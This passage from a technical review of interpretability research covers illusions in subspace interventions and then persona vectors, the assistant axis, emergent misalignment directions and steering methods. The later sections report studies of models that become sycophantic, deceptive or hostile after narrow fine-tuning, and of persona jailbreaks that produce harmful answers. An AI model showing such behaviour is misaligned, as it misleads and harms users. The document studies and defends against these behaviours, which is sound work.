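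The team also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the gap than the original MLP direction had, so the effect seems to depend on where an MLP is in the network and not on what it has learned.

Their other experiment used 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. One pair was the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained one MLP direction so that swapping along it would make the model give the second answer for the first subject. These swaps often worked, but the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, or swapped the whole hidden layer. This may explain why other researchers had found that ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's output weights, worked even in layers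 that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 the ROME edit is close to an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention fails almost completely without the part that has no effect on the output.

### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test, the measurements and the word "illusion".

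They apply the test to h₃, which both sides agree carries the signal in the toy network. Any vector perpendicular to the output weights (0, 2, 1) has no effect on the output, and removing the perpendicular part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so even h₃ would count as an illusion.

This result depends on keeping the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe a swap along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length one. The output is then 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should increase the discrepancy, but in this network it removes it. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling it gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Neither version of the test distinguishes the two directions here, because the network has only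 one output number and whatever remains of any direction points along (0, 2, 1). An MLP in GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish more there.

The dispute about measurement is easier to resolve. Wu and colleagues treat a swap that changes 4% of answers as a null result. They point out that the logit gap can halve without changing an answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads share the position signal, so a single component that removes half the gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer. The two teams' data agree. In the repeat experiment, swaps in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and swaps in the MLP changed 4%. Anyone counting changed answers would not have mistaken the MLP direction for the main signal.

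The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, and the implied hypothesis was that the model returns the source's answer. That is true of any model that gives an answer, and many directions could satisfy it for one pair. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about DAS trained on many inputs and tested on others, though it is still a reason for caution about directions trained on a single example.

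The two sides still disagree about whether the toy network's extra direction is a mistake or a discovery. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises the output by 4, and swapping along (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it by 4. One could therefore say the network holds two more copies of x, whose effects cancel until a swap separates them. Wu and colleagues consider such effects plain facts about how networks distribute information. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of a true explanation, but think cancelling copies are unlikely in real models. The copies would have to cancel almost exactly and exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, even an MLP with random weights.

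Their distinction seems worth keeping when counting dimensions. The cancelling copies add two dimensions to the description of the toy network without changing its output for any ordinary input. Someone who only wants to control the output can ignore the distinction.

### Other directions found by optimisation

Ablation can mislead in the same way because it also measures an activation along a direction and then changes it along that direction. In the toy network, ablating (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the activation for an input of 5 gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), which reduces the output to 0. Ablating h₃ also reduces the output to 0. By the usual test of necessity, the network needs both directions, even though the first combines a number that doesn't affect the output with one that is always zero.

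Any search that rewards a change in output can find such combinations, including the search that produced the optimised refusal cones. The difference in means is safer here because a dormant direction has the same value in both groups, so it contributes nothing to the difference between their averages. In the toy network, the difference between inputs of 5 and 1 is (4, 0, 4), which includes the useless h₁ but leaves out h₂. So a trained direction may outperform the difference in means either because it omits irrelevant content or because it includes a dormant direction.

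Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where most of the refusal experiments took place. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass a swap there, as it can when the swap is in an MLP. They also found no direction after layer 8 that leaves all later components unaffected. This makes the problem less likely, but a direction could still have little effect on later components for the particular prompts in an experiment.

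### Learned subspaces, SAE latents and neurons

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods meant to find a model's variables. It covers the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and school science questions, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method proposes features that hold a given variable, and the benchmark swaps these features between inputs and checks whether the model behaves as predicted. A private test set prevents entrants from fitting their methods to the answers. For the name task, it contains names that don't occur in the public data.

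DAS performed best, and SAE latents did no better than individual neurons. The comparison somewhat favours DAS, which trains on swaps of the variable in question, whereas an SAE trains to reconstruct activations without a target variable. The result shows that searching for a particular variable finds better subspaces for swapping it, but not how many dimensions the variable needs. Testing on held-out names alone wouldn't rule out a dormant pathway either, because the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 had its partial effect on new names and templates.

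*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) summarises a competition based on the benchmark. Entries that used non-linear functions in training improved substantially on earlier scores for finding variables. A rotation can only find linear subspaces, so these entries may have found variables that models store in a curved form.

### Why the map has to be restricted

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines DAS with any learnable invertible map, of which a rotation is one example. The map splits the activation into a subspace for each variable and one more for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The toy network's h₁ belongs in that last subspace, but scoring the search only on the output doesn't favour maps that put it there.

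If the map is unrestricted, a successful swap is almost no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, such maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map could work out the input from the activation, calculate whatever variable the algorithm uses and store it in the first coordinate. After the swap, the reverse map could choose an activation that leads to the required answer, so the map would be running the algorithm regardless of what the network itself did.

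Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a model stores non-linearly. But if they allow more complex maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. The improved scores in the competition are therefore hard to interpret, although the private test set makes simple memorisation less likely.

The number of dimensions a variable has is also well defined only once a researcher has said which maps are allowed. For example, a point on the circle of weekdays has two linear coordinates. Polar coordinates replace these with a radius and an angle, and the angle alone gives the day. With a rotation, the variable would have two dimensions, while with a non-linear map it would have one.

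### Controls for a subspace claim

A subspace should at least be tested on new inputs. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names, the directions it found worked much better on those names than on others. The test should also vary the wording of the prompt and the required answer, as in the price-comparison study. It should include pairs of inputs for which the hypothesis predicts an answer that neither input produces alone, because otherwise a subspace that just carries the source's final answer will pass.

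The same search should fail on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with a 16-number input. It could not raise the score in small networks, but it began to succeed once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. In an untrained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Wu and colleagues found subspaces that scored up to 69%, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. They also found one that made the untrained model favour the words "dog" and "give". In their transfer tests, the untrained model's score fell to 0%, so untrained-model controls and transfer tests work best together.

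A claim that a representation has several dimensions also needs a fair comparison with a single direction. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) adjustable numbers. In Alpaca that is 4,095 for a single direction and over 1.1 million for 300 dimensions, so the larger search can fit far more chance patterns in the training data. Both searches should use the same loss, data and number of restarts, and should be compared on inputs that neither was trained on. Letting the method learn the subspace's size does not replace this comparison. On the position signal in GPT-2, the version of DAS that learns the size kept 14.88% of one layer's attention values, about 114 of 768 dimensions, yet Wu and colleagues report results comparable to those of a single direction.

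Finally, the numbers that affect the output should stay within the range they have on ordinary inputs. Checking only the activation's length would miss the misleading swap in the toy network, because its result, (3, 2, 1), is as long as the ordinary activation for an input of 2.65. Requiring the whole activation to look normal would be too strict. It would reject even the correct swap, which gives (1, 0, 5), because the first and third numbers are always equal on real inputs. The misleading swap fails the right check because it changes h₂ to 2, and h₂ affects the output and is otherwise always 0. In a real model, this check requires knowing which directions the later layers respond to. Makelov and colleagues could do it because earlier work had identified the heads that use the position signal. They found that the MLP normally wrote nearly the same value for both name orders along the direction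 those heads respond to, but the swap made the two values strongly different.

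## Personas and emergent misalignment: single axes within a larger space

Swapping works best when a researcher knows which answer should follow, but no such answer exists for flattery, malice or playing a character. Researchers instead study these behaviours using differences in means, steering and ablation, and usually ask a language model to judge the responses. A single direction can often change such a behaviour considerably, even when the related activations spread over many dimensions.

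### Vectors for character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, extract a direction for a trait using only a plain-language description of it. A pipeline generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then computes the difference between their mean activations. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the contrast for "evil" as coming from system prompts that ask for an evil or a kind character. Researchers can monitor the trait by projecting activations onto the vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

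Averaging yields one vector no matter how many dimensions a trait occupies, so a persona vector can work without being the only direction for its trait. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They also took ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, each the difference between a model playing the role and the same model answering normally. On philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion, they measured how much more probable the agreeing answer was than the other one. The three role vectors reduced this preference 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet no role vector had a cosine similarity with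 the sycophancy vector above 0.17 in absolute value.

As with refusal, two nearly perpendicular vectors could act through the same single dimension. The purpose-built vector points towards sycophancy and the role vectors reduce it, so if that dimension were all they shared, the cosines between them would be negative. In Gemma, the cosines for these three roles are zero or positive. Either the vectors also share content that has no effect on sycophancy, or more than one direction affects sycophancy. The Qwen result is harder to interpret, because ten random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors' reductions were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger.

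The side effects of steering depended on the role and the strength. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen with the Skeptic or Judge vector, it still answered 16 factual questions correctly, but strong steering towards Pacifist made it repeat itself endlessly. Vectors for different traits can also overlap. In small Llama and Qwen models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy vector aligned most closely with the extraversion vector, though this preliminary comparison used only cosine similarity.

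### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the activations over the responses that a judge model rated as in character. In a PCA of these averages, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model.

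The leading component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. It ordered the roles similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's ordinary, out-of-character responses projected close to one end of this component but well inside the range of each of the next nine. The team therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over fully played roles. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading component.

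The choice of data probably enlarges this component. The team averaged responses in which the model fully became the character separately from those in which it still called itself an AI. This produced 377 to 463 vectors, so at least 102 roles contributed both kinds. The two vectors for such a role differ mainly in how much of the assistant remains, which adds variance along this axis. The number of components also depends on the choice of roles.

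Steering gives better evidence that the axis matters. Pushing models away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen tended to adopt human identities with invented life histories, Gemma more often adopted nonhuman ones, and Llama did both about equally. Steering along one direction was enough to move a model out of its default character, but something outside that direction determined which character replaced it.

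Lu and colleagues also found that models drift along the axis without any steering, especially in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature. To limit this, they set a minimum τ for how far an activation h extends along the axis, whose unit vector is v:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation that extends 7 along the axis stays unchanged, and one that extends 3 moves up to 5. The size of the shift varies between inputs, but at any one layer it lies along the same line. Applying the limit at 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without the limit, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter probably still worked with it.

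A model's position on the axis only partly predicts how often it gives harmful answers. In one experiment, models received an instruction to play a role and then a harmful request. Their position after the role-play accounted for only 15 to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. The experiments didn't test whether limiting movement in a second direction would separate the two roles.

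### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Subtracting the model's mean activations on aligned responses from those on misaligned responses to the same prompts gives a direction for it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this with 50 pairs of responses and cautions that the direction may also encode their content or style.

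In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that such a direction could induce or reduce misalignment. Models fine-tuned on different datasets produced similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which suggested one general direction for misbehaviour.

Li and colleagues noticed that the datasets behind this result were similar, since in all of them a user asks for help and gets bad medical, financial or sports advice. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format accounted for part of the gap. In Qwen2.5 32B, the direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

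Ablation didn't transfer between models either. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This shows that the two directions are not interchangeable, but a single readout could still explain the rise. As with the refusal cones, ablating a unit vector r subtracts (r · x)(w · r) from the signal that later layers read along w. If w · r is only −0.04 and the activation x has a component of 50 along r, ablating r raises the signal by 2, because it removes a component that was reducing misalignment. A control that ablates other directions with equally large components would help to show how unusual this is.

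Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a common structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B identical responses in four domains, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. SVD of the differences between the two conditions gave a four-dimensional subspace for each domain. The average squared cosine between these subspaces was 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more (0.80), so a large overlap is not unique to personas. However, most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

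Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, when the model generated its answers, eliminated 36% of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems more important for learning the behaviour than for producing it. But removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked bad characters in general.

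The subspace overlaps with the assistant axis, with an average cosine of 0.57 across three layers. When Nadaf's intervention left the assistant direction in place, misalignment still fell to zero, so losing that direction doesn't explain the effect. The study doesn't establish that the subspace needs four dimensions, because Nadaf chose that number in advance and reports no comparison with the best single direction. The reverse experiment made the original model misaligned in up to 45.4% of answers, but it added a fixed direction, so it doesn't show whether four dimensions are needed either.

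Misalignment also varies in form. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles across these behaviours. The profiles describe behaviour rather than activations, so they don't show how many internal directions are involved. Some of the differences may also be noise, since each model was fine-tuned only once on each dataset.

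### Vectors that work on some inputs and reverse on others

Average effects can hide failures on individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure these failures systematically. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions, with Llama-2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they added the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the logit of the answer that showed the trait minus the logit of the other answer. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, but on several datasets the slope was negative for almost half the questions.

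If the logit difference were a fixed linear function of the activation, adding a vector would have the same effect on every question with the same answer labels. Some of the variation in effect between questions came from those labels. For example, a vector might raise the logit of the answer showing the trait by 1 and also raise the logit of answer A by 1.5. The logit difference then rises by 2.5 when the trait answer is A and falls by 0.5 when it is B. If the trait answer is B in half the questions, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that half, even though the trait has only one direction and the vector includes it.

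Biases of this kind persisted even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they computed the vectors. The biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. The team suggested, but didn't test, that some traits might correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model, which would be a reason to use more than one direction. Datasets that were easier to steer in one model tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the choice of questions probably matters more than the model.

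Later work found ways to predict which steering vectors will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are well separated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how closely a concept lines up with the model's output projection. Across concepts, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models.

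Predicting which prompts will respond to steering is harder. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found no correlation between the similarity of two prompts' difference vectors and the similarity of their responses to steering, for a fixed concept in Gemma 2B. Giving each prompt its own vector may therefore not make steering reliable unless the method for choosing that vector uses more than the difference between a pair of activations.

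### One vector compared with larger interventions

Conceptors are one alternative to a single vector. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, collected activations from 100 pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment, political leaning or signs of depression. From the average R of the products xxᵀ, they computed the matrix

C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

where α sets how much the matrix lets through. Multiplying an activation by C scales it along each eigenvector of R by σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the corresponding eigenvalue. With α = 1, a direction with σ = 9 keeps 90% of its length and one with σ = 0.1 keeps only 9%. C is thus a softer version of projection onto a subspace.

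Across three small models, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report that conceptors matched or outperformed additive steering at layers where the concept's activations spread over several dimensions. Conceptors produced degenerate outputs 13% of the time, compared with 58% for additive methods. The comparison was unequal because the conceptor matrix C can retain up to 200 directions, while the baseline used one vector. The type of operation could also explain the more coherent outputs, since multiplying by C never lengthens an activation, whereas adding a large enough vector can push it far outside its normal range.

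The two methods have slightly different targets. R is computed from both poles pooled, so swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" wouldn't change it. The matrix alone can therefore preserve sentiment-related content but can't determine which sentiment to produce. The conceptor's leading directions contain most of the difference in means, but this doesn't establish the paper's claim that a conceptor can achieve any effect of additive steering.

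*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares more methods under more similar conditions. For every method and concept, the study tuned the settings by cross-validation and used the same grid of strengths. Its own method (CCS) uses a subspace to filter the steering vector but still adds only one vector. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each entry of the activation at several layers, so its effect depends on the input. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations, here within a fixed plane. The scores below are for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale of 0 to 2 for AxBench, a test with many different concepts, and 0 to 100 for the other two:

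| Method | AxBench | Personality traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Rotation in a plane | 0.25 | 62.8 | 27.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| CCS, fixed settings | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned settings | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, tuned CCS beat the best competing steering method by 48 to 70% in the three models tested, although asking for the concept in the prompt worked even better. Some of the gain came from tuning two settings that the difference in means lacks. With those settings fixed, CCS scored slightly lower than the difference in means on personality traits.

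The filter also uses examples of other concepts to remove irrelevant content. When about 90% of the training examples came from one topic, the unfiltered vector's score fell by 46% and the filtered vector's by 12%. Removing the topic direction by hand worked about as well as the filter. So improving a single vector can produce a gain as large as any in this comparison, without adding steering dimensions.

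Linear-AcT scored higher than the difference in means on personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B (82.9 against 75.2) and Qwen3 8B (81.6 against 77.2), but lower on emotions in all three models. The low scores for rotation are probably not evidence against planes, because a grid designed for the length of an added vector may be a poor way to choose an angle. *Angular Steering* presents rotation as a generalisation of both addition and ablation, so with suitable settings rotation should at least come close to the difference in means.
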